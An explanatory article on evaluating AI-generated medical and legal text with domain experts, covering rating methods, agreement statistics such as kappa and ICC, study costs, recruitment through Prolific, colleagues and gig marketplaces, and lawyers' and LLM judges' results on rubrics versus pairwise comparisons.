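# Recruiting domain experts to evaluate AI-generated text: costs, limited participant pools and automated judging

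## What expert evaluation of AI-generated text involves

In expert evaluation, domain experts (people with training or a licence in a field) judge text that an AI system has written for that field. Physicians read machine-written summaries of patient records, lawyers read machine-drafted memos, and their ratings help determine whether a system is good enough to use. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Lay raters, whom researchers often recruit online, have no training in the field.

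Suppose a hospital's LLM summarizes the record of a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A clinic has just prescribed her trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection. A pharmacist has noted in the record that the two drugs interact and that her clotting needs an early check. The summary clearly describes her diagnoses, the infection and both drugs but omits the pharmacist's warning. A lay rater who compares it with the record finds every sentence true and passes it. A physician would reject it for omitting the warning, because the antibiotic inhibits an enzyme that helps break down warfarin and probably also disrupts the gut bacteria that supply vitamin K, which clotting needs. *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, a review, cites several studies that link this combination to hospital admissions for bleeding.

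The patient is invented, but this type of failure is common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products that write notes from medical consultations. Missing or wrong allergy and medication details made up the largest group of failures. Omissions are hard to catch because they leave nothing on the page to check. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for them into three steps: reading the chart, deciding which facts matter clinically, and checking whether the summary covers them. A careful lay rater could do the first and last steps, but the second takes a medical education.

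False statements are sometimes easier to catch, because a rater can check each claim against the record, but a wrong claim can also match a line in the record. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, physicians caught a summary that gave the final plan as "follow-up labs/psych recommendations". The record did contain that plan, but it was an interim one from a handover between staff, and the final decision was that the patient could safely go home. A rater who doesn't know how emergency notes are put together would find the matching line and accept the claim. A legal memo can mislead in the same way if it states a rule correctly but leaves out the later decision that narrowed it.

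Evaluators can't tell from the quality of the prose whether a text contains errors. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested its rating form partly on bad summaries, which it produced by instructing models to include errors. Even then, no summary received the lowest score for comprehensibility.

### Why word-overlap scores do not do the job

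Before LLMs, researchers scored summaries automatically, largely by counting shared words. The best-known family of scores is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which compares a generated text with a reference text, usually written by a person. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the score is the fraction of words that belong to that sequence.

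If the reference sentence is "patient is a former drinker", then "patient is a former smoker" matches four of its five words and scores 0.8, while "She gave up alcohol years ago" matches none and scores 0. The higher-scoring sentence is wrong. The physicians who reviewed the emergency summaries found this error in practice, when a former drinker who had never smoked was described as a former smoker.

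Newer scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning, so they give some credit for paraphrase. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still groups them with ROUGE as insensitive to factual accuracy and clinical relevance. These scores don't account for how much a missing fact matters, so omitting a warfarin warning lowers the score about as much as omitting any other sentence of the same length.

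In daily use, there is no reference summary to compare with the LLM's, because the reference would be the very document the hospital wanted the LLM to write. Researchers can compare the summary with the source record instead, but *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) reports that discharge summaries from a hospital database, with no AI involved, scored only 28% on single-word overlap with the patients' notes and under 10% on two-word sequences. Low scores are expected because a good summary leaves out most of the record, so they are not evidence that a summary is bad.

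### Three rating tasks

Studies usually give the expert one of three tasks, or a mixture of them.

With a **rating scale**, evaluators give a number for each of several qualities. The instrument just mentioned, PDSQI-9 for short, covers nine, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, succinct and well organized. Physicians score nearly all of them from 1 to 5 and answer yes or no on whether the language is stigmatizing. The summary without the warfarin warning would lose points under "thorough", which covers all pertinent patient issues. Scales let physicians record degrees of quality, but two physicians can see the same defect and still disagree on whether it makes the summary a 3 or a 2. Croxford and colleagues note in their review that adding levels to a scale tends to increase disagreement.

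A **rubric** is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, though some papers also call a rating scale a rubric. For the warfarin patient, it might give two points for naming warfarin as a current drug and five for the interaction warning, and take away five for any drug that isn't in the record. Each decision is then close to a yes or no, which is simpler and arguably more objective, but a yes-or-no criterion treats a small lapse like a large one. Much of the expert work moves from reading answers to writing criteria, and anything the rubric's writer didn't foresee has no effect on the score.

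In a **pairwise comparison**, raters choose the better of two texts without scoring either, so they don't need to agree on what a score of 3 means. The result only ranks the two texts, and both may be unsafe, so some studies add a scale. In *AgenticSum* (2026), raters saw a clinical note with two summaries of it, picked the summary with more unsupported content, and then scored each for severity from 1 to 5.

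In less common designs, the expert marks and counts individual errors, or edits the text until it is acceptable, with the amount of editing used as the score.

### The steps of a study

Recruiting evaluators starts with asking who will use the text. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* that raters should resemble the real users. For a tool that advises clinicians, the raters should be clinicians, whom researchers mostly recruit from their own institution. Lay raters are the right people to judge whether a patient leaflet is understandable, but not whether it is correct.

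Researchers then check credentials, and physicians vary widely in experience and specialty. The PDSQI-9 team used five junior physicians, one to five years past graduation, and two senior physicians with at least ten years. For questions about stress injuries of bone, *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* used five specialists with at least 15 years' experience each. The right choice depends on whether the task calls for general clinical competence or for knowledge that few clinicians have.

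The raters are then trained. For PDSQI-9, three senior physicians scored three example cases, which then served as reference material in a live session. The raters had practice days on which to raise disagreements, scored three more cases independently, and began the actual evaluation only once they agreed well enough. Tam and colleagues recommend a similar process: write a guideline, train the raters, try it on a small batch, discuss the differences, and revise the guideline, repeating until Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, reaches 0.7. Agreement reached this way partly reflects the guideline, so experts who never saw it might agree less.

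Experts rate the texts independently and ideally blind, without knowing which system or person wrote them. Blinding can require editing the texts. The team in the bone-injury study cut each model's characteristic opening and closing phrases and removed the reference lists, in case a rater recognized the style.

Finally, someone has to settle disagreements between the experts. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians separately label sentences from patient records, and a third annotator decided where they differed. The two clinicians in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. Other teams take the mean or median score. Each method gives one rating per text, but researchers have to calculate agreement statistics from the ratings made before any discussion, since afterwards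 everyone agrees.

### Measuring agreement

If two experts give the same text very different ratings, neither rating is much use as a measurement. The obvious check is raw agreement, the share of texts they rate the same, but this can be high even when the experts exercise no judgement, because two people who accept nearly every text will agree on most of them.

**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

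κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By one common convention, values above 0.8 are strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate. On scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

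Suppose two physicians each judge 100 summaries as acceptable or not. Nearly all the summaries in one set are acceptable, compared with about half in the other.

| | Mostly acceptable | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first physician accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second physician accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 0 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.905 | 0.50 |
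| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

In the first set, each physician accepts 95 of 100 summaries, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their raw agreement is 90%, which puts kappa slightly below zero. The two never agreed on which summary was bad, which is what they were asked to judge. Real data can look similar. The experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067.

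Statisticians have argued about this pattern, the "kappa paradox", since Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990. One view is that the low kappa is accurate. The other is that it is too low for good raters who happened to receive few bad texts. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text in which both annotators gave almost every item a 4 or a 5, takes the second view and prefers Gwet's AC2, a coefficient designed to stay reliable when one rating dominates. Another substitute, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half. It would give 0.80 for both sets in the table, hiding the fact that the first pair of physicians never agreed that a summary was bad. A low kappa in a lopsided sample is weak evidence that the raters are poor, but a high substitute coefficient doesn't show that they can spot a bad text.

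It helps to measure agreement on each verdict separately. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, do this by dividing the number of texts to which both raters gave that verdict by the average number to which each gave it. For "accept" in the first set, this is 90/95, or 0.95; for "reject" it is 0/5, or 0. This is the same as the F1 score used in machine learning, which combines precision (the share of a judge's "criterion met" verdicts that the expert confirms) with recall (the share of the expert's "criterion met" verdicts that the judge also gives). **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met", so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. Macro-F1 does not correct for chance. If 95% of criteria are met, a judge that answers "met" every time still scores 0.49.

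For numerical scores the usual measure is the **intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)**, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts and not from the raters. In the simplest model, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out, each score is an overall mean plus the text's true deviation from it plus noise, and

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance from noise)

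If the variance between texts is 1.0 and the variance from noise is 0.5, the ICC is 0.67. If the same raters scored texts of nearly equal quality, with a between-text variance of 0.1, the ICC would fall to 0.17 even though the raters were just as careful. A test set with deliberately bad summaries, like the one for PDSQI-9, will therefore tend to give a higher ICC than typical output from one decent model.

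Two further choices can change the ICC considerably. An "absolute agreement" ICC counts it as error when one physician always scores a point lower than another, while a "consistency" ICC does not. Some studies, including the one for PDSQI-9, report the ICC for the average of several raters. Averaging five raters' scores cuts the noise variance in the example to a fifth, which raises the ICC from 0.67 for a single rater to 0.91 for the panel's average.

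### What a study costs

The cost of the ratings follows from a short formula:

Cost = texts × raters per text × minutes per rating / 60 × hourly pay × (1 + platform fee)

For pairwise comparisons, "texts" means pairs. The minutes include reading the source document, which can take much longer than reading the summary. The platform fee is the commission, as a fraction of pay, that a crowdsourcing platform charges. Researchers use these websites to pay registered people to do short tasks. To illustrate with invented round figures, if three physicians rate each of 100 summaries and each rating takes ten minutes, the work takes 50 hours. At $100 an hour and a 30% fee, it costs $6,500. Because the terms are multiplied together, having two experts rate each text costs twice as much as having one. The formula gives a lower bound because it leaves out training, writing rubrics, checking credentials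 and settling disagreements.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to score or compare texts written by AI systems; some sources call it an autograder. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), the idea spread after Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human preferences in 2023. The user writes a prompt containing the task, the material to assess, the criteria and the required answer format, sometimes with a few scored examples. In their 2025 study, Croxford and colleagues gave the model the same patient notes, summary and PDSQI-9 instructions that the physicians had received. Unlike ROUGE, an LLM judge needs no reference text, and it can perform any of the three rating tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) holds that researchers should compare a judge's verdicts with human ratings to determine whether they deserve trust, so a team that wants to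 use a judge in place of experts has to recruit some experts first.

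## How many qualified experts can be recruited: platform figures and recruitment records

In *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, the crowdsourcing platform Prolific advertises a pool of over 200,000 participants, including more than 20,000 verified healthcare professionals in 42 countries. Prolific also offers finance professionals, but it is still building that network and doesn't give its size. It has no separate network for lawyers. In its help page *Domain Experts*, Prolific groups them with specialists in medicine, finance and AI research in a category of senior professionals.

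Earlier figures from the same company are hard to reconcile with these. In early 2025, Prolific claimed in *Train your models with verified domain expert participants, on demand* to have more than 54,000 experts in science, law, medicine and other fields. That April, *Introducing Domain Experts* (Zauhy, 2025) announced a service with over 1,500 verified experts. The first number is 36 times the second, mostly because they count different people. All of the 54,000 had passed an identity check, but Prolific verified their skills only on request, so someone listed as a lawyer might only have described themselves as one. Prolific had reviewed the credentials and work experience of the 1,500 and tested their skills.

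The later rise from 1,500 experts in all fields to 20,000 in healthcare alone may have come partly from new recruits and partly from Prolific checking the licences of people already on the platform. The category is also wider now, since the count of 20,000 includes nurses and allied health professionals, while Zauhy's examples of healthcare experts were all doctors, such as neurologists and dermatologists.

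Companies also differ in whether they count people who have registered or people who work. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* reports 200,000 active participants and over a million more on a waiting list. Its competitor Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with college degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, according to The Verge, as quoted on beSpacific, a law librarian's blog. That figure doesn't show how many of them have worked recently, and most people with a degree can't judge a specialist text such as a discharge summary.

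Even active participants don't work much. Sacra's *Prolific*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the total time worked on the platform in 2025 at over 8 million hours. Spread over 200,000 people, that is about 40 hours each. A study that needs ten hours from each physician therefore needs a quarter of the average participant's annual work, and physicians probably have less spare time than most.

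### From a pool to a panel

Researchers need to know how large the participant pool is for their study, counting only people who are active and meet its entry conditions. Suppose a US hospital wants cardiologists to rate summaries like the one for the warfarin patient, and some of the notes are in Spanish. In the calculation below, only the starting figure comes from Prolific, and each percentage is an invented share of the people in the row above.

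| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Verified healthcare professional | | 20,000 |
| Physician | 25% | 5,000 |
| Licensed in the US | 30% | 1,500 |
| Cardiologist | 4% | 60 |
| Reads clinical notes in Spanish | 15% | 9 |
| Free for ten hours this month | one third | 3 |

If the study needs three raters per summary, it can barely proceed, and only if all three accept the offered pay and nobody drops out. Without the Spanish notes, the team would have 20 people to choose from. With the Spanish notes but physicians of any specialty, it would have 75. The specialty requirement causes most of the loss, so a team should consider carefully whether its task needs a specialist.

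Real shares are harder to multiply than invented ones because the requirements are related. Senior cardiologists probably have fewer free hours than recently qualified doctors, so applying the platform's average availability to them would overestimate how many could take part. Researchers don't have to estimate every share, though, because Prolific shows them how many experts match their chosen expertise before they launch a study. That count still includes people who will ignore the invitation, but it is far more informative than the 20,000. If papers reported it next to the number who took part, readers could judge how selective recruitment had been.

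### Checking credentials

The most direct check compares a person's claim with an official register. Prolific uses the General Medical Council (GMC) register of doctors in the UK and the US database of National Provider Identifiers (NPIs), the numbers given to healthcare providers. Both are public, so an impostor could copy an entry, and the check works only if the platform also confirms that the participant is the person on the register. Prolific runs an identity check on everyone in its pool.

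A General Medical Council (GMC) entry shows whether a doctor currently holds a licence to practise. The US government issues a National Provider Identifier (NPI) without confirming that the holder is licensed, so a careful team would also look up the licence with the state board that issues it.

Many kinds of expertise have no professional register, so platforms rely on tests and documents. According to Zauhy, programmers solve coding problems, and native speakers test the fluency of language specialists. Scientists take a test in their field, and Prolific reviews their publications and h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work. Healthcare professionals submit licence documents and complete a clinical assessment. A test can show that a licensed person's knowledge is out of date, but candidates who take it at home can get answers from a chatbot.

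Neither a licence nor a test score shows that someone is good at rating. Few clinicians have practised comparing a summary with a long record and scoring what is missing, so the PDSQI-9 team gave even its physicians training and practice days.

### Two studies that recruited clinicians on Prolific

*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALFA, a method for training models to ask patients better follow-up questions. The team needed medical experts to check exam questions and rank the models' output, so they searched Prolific for people in the US who had listed their job as physician, nurse, pharmacist or paramedic. Because participants report these jobs themselves, the team added a test of four questions that two medical researchers had annotated. The hardest question was worth two points and the others one each. Participants needed more than two of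 the five points to pass, and the paper reports how many failed.

Forty people responded and 12 passed. The 30% pass rate is imprecise because the sample is so small (95% confidence interval about 18% to 45%). It is also a poor guide to how many had lied about their jobs, because a real paramedic could fail a question about diagnosis and an impostor could pass by luck. If the test questions had five options like the others in the task, someone who guessed every answer would have about a 10% chance of passing.

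The paper lists the 12 panel members as four nurses, two pharmacists, two physicians and one medical assistant, which adds up to nine. Medical assistants were also not among the four roles the team had searched for. This may just be a reporting error, but it leaves a substantial gap in a study whose human evidence rests on "medical experts", because readers can't tell whether the panel included two physicians or as many as five.

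The team also reports that recruitment constraints left 23 of the 298 exam questions with only one expert, although it assigned up to three to each question. Pay may have contributed. Li and colleagues offered $20 an hour. Prolific requires at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12 for ordinary participants, but Zauhy recommended at least $100 for healthcare professionals, $50 for scientists and programmers, and $30 for language specialists. A physician who accepts $20 an hour is probably unusual, perhaps early in training or between jobs.

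Han, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited a much larger group of 159 clinicians for *MedConceal*, also through Prolific, using filters for healthcare job roles and English fluency. The clinicians talked to a simulated patient who was hiding a worry, such as a fear of a treatment or its cost, and tried to bring it out and respond to it. The researchers compared them with AI systems on the same task.

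Much of the difference between 12 and 159 may come from the screening. A job-role filter depends on participants' profiles being accurate. Li and colleagues didn't trust those profiles, so they used a short test, which eliminated 70% of their respondents. Nobody knows how many of the 159 would have passed the same test. Their average age was 31, 65% reported one to five years of experience, and about 42% described themselves as general doctors without a specialty. The youngest was 20, an age at which almost nobody has finished medical school, though the filter covered healthcare roles in general.

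A young, mostly generalist group is a reasonable choice for testing everyday communication, and Han and colleagues limited the cases to common conditions so that rare ones wouldn't put the clinicians at a disadvantage. They also treat the human scores as a reference point, not a gold standard. The clinicians, who as a group had short careers, did better than the AI systems at addressing a patient's main worry. Doctors with 20 years of practice might have done better still, or worse if they had picked up bad habits.

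### Recruiting through colleagues and acquaintances

Some researchers recruit experts without using platforms. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, compared answers from three LLMs with answers by human therapists. They recruited 150 lay users on Prolific, all in November 2024, but judged public platforms unsuitable for recruiting therapists because the platforms lacked a reliable way to verify credentials. Instead, they used internal mailing lists and snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know, and recruited 23 licensed therapists between November 2024 and January 2025.

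The objection to platforms was stronger then, because Prolific did not announce its verified experts until a few months later. Mailing lists and personal contacts also have a weakness as a way to check credentials, because they depend on colleagues knowing who is licensed. But they did reach people with longer careers. Nearly half of the therapists had more than ten years of experience, and over half had a doctorate.

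There were still too few therapists to cover all the questions. The study used 90 questions, and each participant rated the answers to three of them. The lay users supplied 450 such ratings, an average of five per question. The therapists supplied 69, so at least 21 questions had no therapist's rating. The averages across all questions are still usable, but the study could not have measured how closely two therapists agree on a typical answer.

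The experts were paid less than the lay users. Each lay user received $10 for about 15 minutes, while the 23 therapists were entered in a draw for a single $100 gift card, worth a little over $4 per person on average. The therapists presumably took part out of interest in the subject or as a favour. Therapists with strong views for or against AI may have been more willing than others to take part.

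Tam and colleagues found in their review that hospital teams usually recruit their own colleagues. For *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) recruited eight physicians by snowball sampling at two Boston hospitals in the same system. The physicians answered questions about heart failure patients, sometimes with an AI-written summary and sometimes with the record alone. Only one was a cardiologist, even though the hospitals were large and the study was about heart failure.

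Colleagues are easy to verify and already know the record system. But they also share the hospital's habits of writing and reading notes, so a summary that suits them might confuse a physician elsewhere. They may also judge the tool more kindly because they know the researchers. All eight physicians said they were likely to use the summaries in practice, although access to the summaries did not significantly shorten the task. Verma et al. name the small sample and the single hospital system as limitations, and suggest that the physicians may have had benefits in mind that the test did not capture. Politeness could also explain the physicians' answers, and a study with only colleagues can't rule that out.

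For legal text, a team can ask a law firm to have its lawyers rate the text as part of its pro bono programme. The firm vouches for its lawyers' credentials, and the researchers save fees that few of them could afford. But large commercial firms are the most likely to have a formal programme, and their lawyers may know little about evictions or welfare benefits, which people without a lawyer might well ask a chatbot about. The partners also decide who takes part, and may choose junior lawyers because their time costs the firm less. A firm considering buying or selling a legal AI tool also has a stake in the result.

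### Confidential records

Patient confidentiality often determines how researchers can recruit experts, even before they consider bias or pay. Verma and colleagues used real patient records and ran the LLM behind the hospital's firewall, on a system that complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their physicians took part by video call but needed permission to open the records, which people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform don't have.

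The three studies that recruited partly or wholly outside a hospital all used text that was already public. Two of them, by Li and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, used posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask volunteers health questions. The third, by Wang and colleagues, used questions from a public counselling site. Experts anywhere in the world can rate public text, but using it changes what they can test. A forum post is a few paragraphs by a patient, while a hospital record can contain hundreds or thousands of notes by dozens of people. A panel that rates answers to forum posts learns little about whether an LLM can find one pharmacist's warning in such a record.

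De-identification is a middle option. It removes names and other details that could reveal who a patient is, and HIPAA allows hospitals to share records that meet its standard. The work is slow for long free-text notes, where a relative's name or an unusual job can appear anywhere. It can also remove information that the evaluation needs. One accepted method removes all dates except the year, but the pharmacist's warning in the warfarin case is about a blood test due within days. Researchers can preserve the sequence of events by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same interval, but under HIPAA this generally requires a different method, in which a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. Invented records avoid the need for de-identification and let outside physicians take part, but whoever writes them has to think of the oddities that real records contain.

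Lawyers face a similar limit because they owe their clients confidentiality. A firm can't simply hand real memos to outside raters, so researchers who want a broad panel have to use published cases or invented facts.

### The market for the same people

AI companies need doctors and lawyers too, mainly to produce and grade material for training their models. Many hire them through marketplaces such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. This work can be almost identical to expert evaluation. For example, Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors who grade an AI system's financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics.

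PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing an October Bloomberg report, lists advertised pay of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) mentioned pay of hundreds of dollars an hour in some cases.

Most advertisements offer much less than $400. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks these marketplaces' public job boards and calculates a median advertised rate for each. On December 4, 2026, the medians for law roles ranged from $20 to $141 an hour across 11 platforms, and those for medicine and nursing from $37 to $180 across 15. Some of that spread arises because platforms hire in different countries, but rates also vary widely among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance together,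 the median for those jobs was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. That category could include both a senior surgeon and a junior bookkeeper, so seniority probably explains part of the remaining difference.

The best-known workforce figure is Mercor's 30,000, which is reported in several versions. A feature in The Verge by Josh Dzieza reports that around 30,000 professionals work on the platform each week. Fortune reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in the whole of 2025, 80% of them in the US. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. Each version originates with Mercor. They can all be true, but a year's hiring and a week's workforce are different quantities, and neither is a count of doctors and lawyers, since Mercor's contractors also include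 writers and graphic designers.

If Mercor pays $4 million a day, seven days a week, to 30,000 people, they earn an average of about $930 a week. According to Fortune, some contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. Average pay would be about $93 an hour if contractors averaged ten hours a week and about $23 if they averaged 40, so $400 an hour is far from typical in either case.

Advertised rates also don't account for time without work. Dzieza describes projects that stopped without warning and workers who waited weeks for the next one. Some turned off the time-tracking software and worked unpaid to meet their targets. On one project, thousands of people lost work that paid $21 an hour and were then invited to do the same job for $16. His interviews are good evidence of what can happen but not of how common it is, because people with grievances may have been more willing to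 talk.

These conditions affect who is available. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. A consultant with a full clinic is unlikely to wait for a message that tasks have arrived. Researchers who recruit from the same marketplaces may also hire contractors who have already helped to train the model under test. Contractors usually don't know which company the work was for, and those who find out have signed agreements not to tell.

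### Does high pay enlarge the pool?

High pay could help academics by drawing more experts into this work, and there are signs that the supply has grown. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, from November 2025, put Mercor's payments at over $1.5 million a day, and the figure reported the following August was more than double that. It also notes that some contractors do the work alongside their regular jobs, which adds hours that weren't available before. Prolific's count of verified experts rose over roughly the same period. But larger payments may reflect higher rates or longer hours for the same people, and Prolific's count partly reflects a wider definition. New experts also don't help academics if AI companies buy all their time.

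The argument that academics are being priced out rests mostly on comparing rates. Prolific usually charges academic and non-profit customers a platform fee of 33.3%, and companies 42.8%. At the recommended $100, an hour of a physician's time costs a university about $133 and a company about $143. This discount is small compared with the difference between university and company budgets. Li and colleagues' $20 came to about $27 with the academic fee, and the same physician could now see advertisements for medical work at $180 an hour. Yet Han and colleagues found 159 clinicians on Prolific while this market was booming, so academics can still recruit many experts if they accept young generalists.

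These records can't isolate the effect of pay, because the studies also differed in other ways. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning different hourly rates for the same task to members of one verified pool, then comparing how many accept, how experienced they are and how well they rate the text. If $200 an hour attracted specialists who ignored offers of $100, academics with ordinary budgets would be missing the people they find hardest to reach. If it attracted only more junior doctors, the competition would matter less than the advertisements suggest.

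## What expert evaluation costs and how small the studies stay: project accounts and literature reviews

Few expert evaluations fully record the hours they took, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. The study asked 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work by rubric and by pairwise comparison, to find out which method works better. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours, which the team values at $48,500.

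That sum is the estimated value of the lawyers' time, and nobody paid it. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms and took part through pro bono programmes, and the team valued their time at $1,000 an hour. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert-labelled data, and the team valued their time at $125 an hour. These rates imply that the firm lawyers contributed only about 21 of the 242 hours, but that those 21 hours account for about 43% of the total value. At $125 an hour for everyone, the total would have been about $30,000, and at $1,000 about $242,000. A team planning a similar study would get a more useful estimate by applying its own rate to the hours.

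### What the lawyers' hours bought

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to answer the arguments in a summary judgment brief, and another is to draw up a checklist for closing a share purchase. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

No answer key exists for which of two legal memos is better, so Yang and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at three levels, "intermediate", "good" and "excellent". The levels differed in six qualities, such as depth of analysis and precision. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged these differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. A rating method succeeded if it ranked the three levels in the intended order.

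Each lawyer alternated between the methods, scoring three documents against the rubric on one task and making three pairwise comparisons among three documents on the next. The team also gave the same work to LLM judges.

| | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: median minutes per judgement | 4.73 | 1.92 |
| Lawyers: rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
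| Lawyers: single judgements in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4: single judgements in the intended order | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini: single judgements in the intended order | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8: single judgements in the intended order | 46.5% | 89.0% |

The rank correlation is 1 if two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. With three documents, swapping two adjacent documents lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly on this measure, while rubrics barely did better than chance.

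The gap is much smaller for single judgements, where guessing would score 50%. The difference comes from pooling the judgements of, on average, 17 lawyers for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is independently right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, but a majority of three is right only about 74% of the time. A team that can afford only three experts therefore shouldn't expect a result close to the 0.908.

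The poor result for rubrics may also be due to these particular rubrics. When the team compared documents from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In five rubrics they examined closely, most criteria concerned completeness, so a more precise or better reasoned document could easily score no higher.

The estimate of 1.92 minutes is probably too low for a study that uses two new documents in every pair, which would reduce the time saving. A lawyer who compares three documents in all three pairs reads three documents to give three judgements, but would have to read six if every pair were new. The documents themselves affect the time even more. Experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, took about an hour per comparison.

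### The effect of length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the document at the higher level was also the longer one, so someone who always picked the longer document would have done far better than the lawyers.

To see how much length mattered, the team invited lawyers back, and twelve of them judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. Each pair had the same excellent document but a new version of the weaker one, which was now the longer of the two. The share of pairs in which these lawyers preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

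Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% of the excellent documents' advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 57% for the remaining share.

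Much of the difference that the comparisons detected could have been word count, which weakens the case that comparisons are better at detecting quality. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions and risks, and a weak memo may have improved when Claude rewrote it at greater length.

The most experienced lawyers agreed less often with the intended order, which is another reason to doubt it. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-level document in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%. The senior group had just seven lawyers, so the difference may not hold in a larger sample. If it does, either senior lawyers are worse at this task or their criteria for an excellent memo differ from those in the prompt.

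The same doubt applies to the LLM judges. All eight that the team tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89% of comparisons, well above the lawyers' rate. Its choices may reflect the quality of the legal work, but they may also reflect a bias toward longer documents or toward the style that another Claude model produces when told to produce excellent work.

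GPT-5.4 did worse than chance with rubrics because of the deductions. It gave excellent documents more positive points than intermediate ones on average (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9), probably because longer documents contain more to penalize. The average total was slightly lower for excellent documents (7.3 versus 7.5). When the team ignored deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of the tasks instead of 37%. The same change made little difference for the lawyers' scores. A team that plans to use its rubric with an LLM judge should therefore check the positive and negative points separately.

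### What other projects paid

*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 850 questions on Chinese law took about three hours of work and cost over 100 yuan (RMB) in labour, for a total of about 2,550 hours and at least 85,000 yuan. The hourly rate was therefore at least about 33 yuan, or roughly $5. The team says this matches the local market. The 39 experts were practitioners from law firms and doctoral candidates, all of whom had passed the national legal qualification exam.

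The three hours covered writing and checking a question and its reference answer, not rating any AI-written text. This differs from the expert work in *JudgmentBench* because a question and its rubric can be reused for every new model, while each new answer needs a new reading. Shi and colleagues tested 24 models, which produced 20,400 answers, and used an LLM judge instead of experts to rate them. If an expert spent ten minutes on each answer, reading them all once would take 3,400 hours, more than it took to write the whole benchmark.

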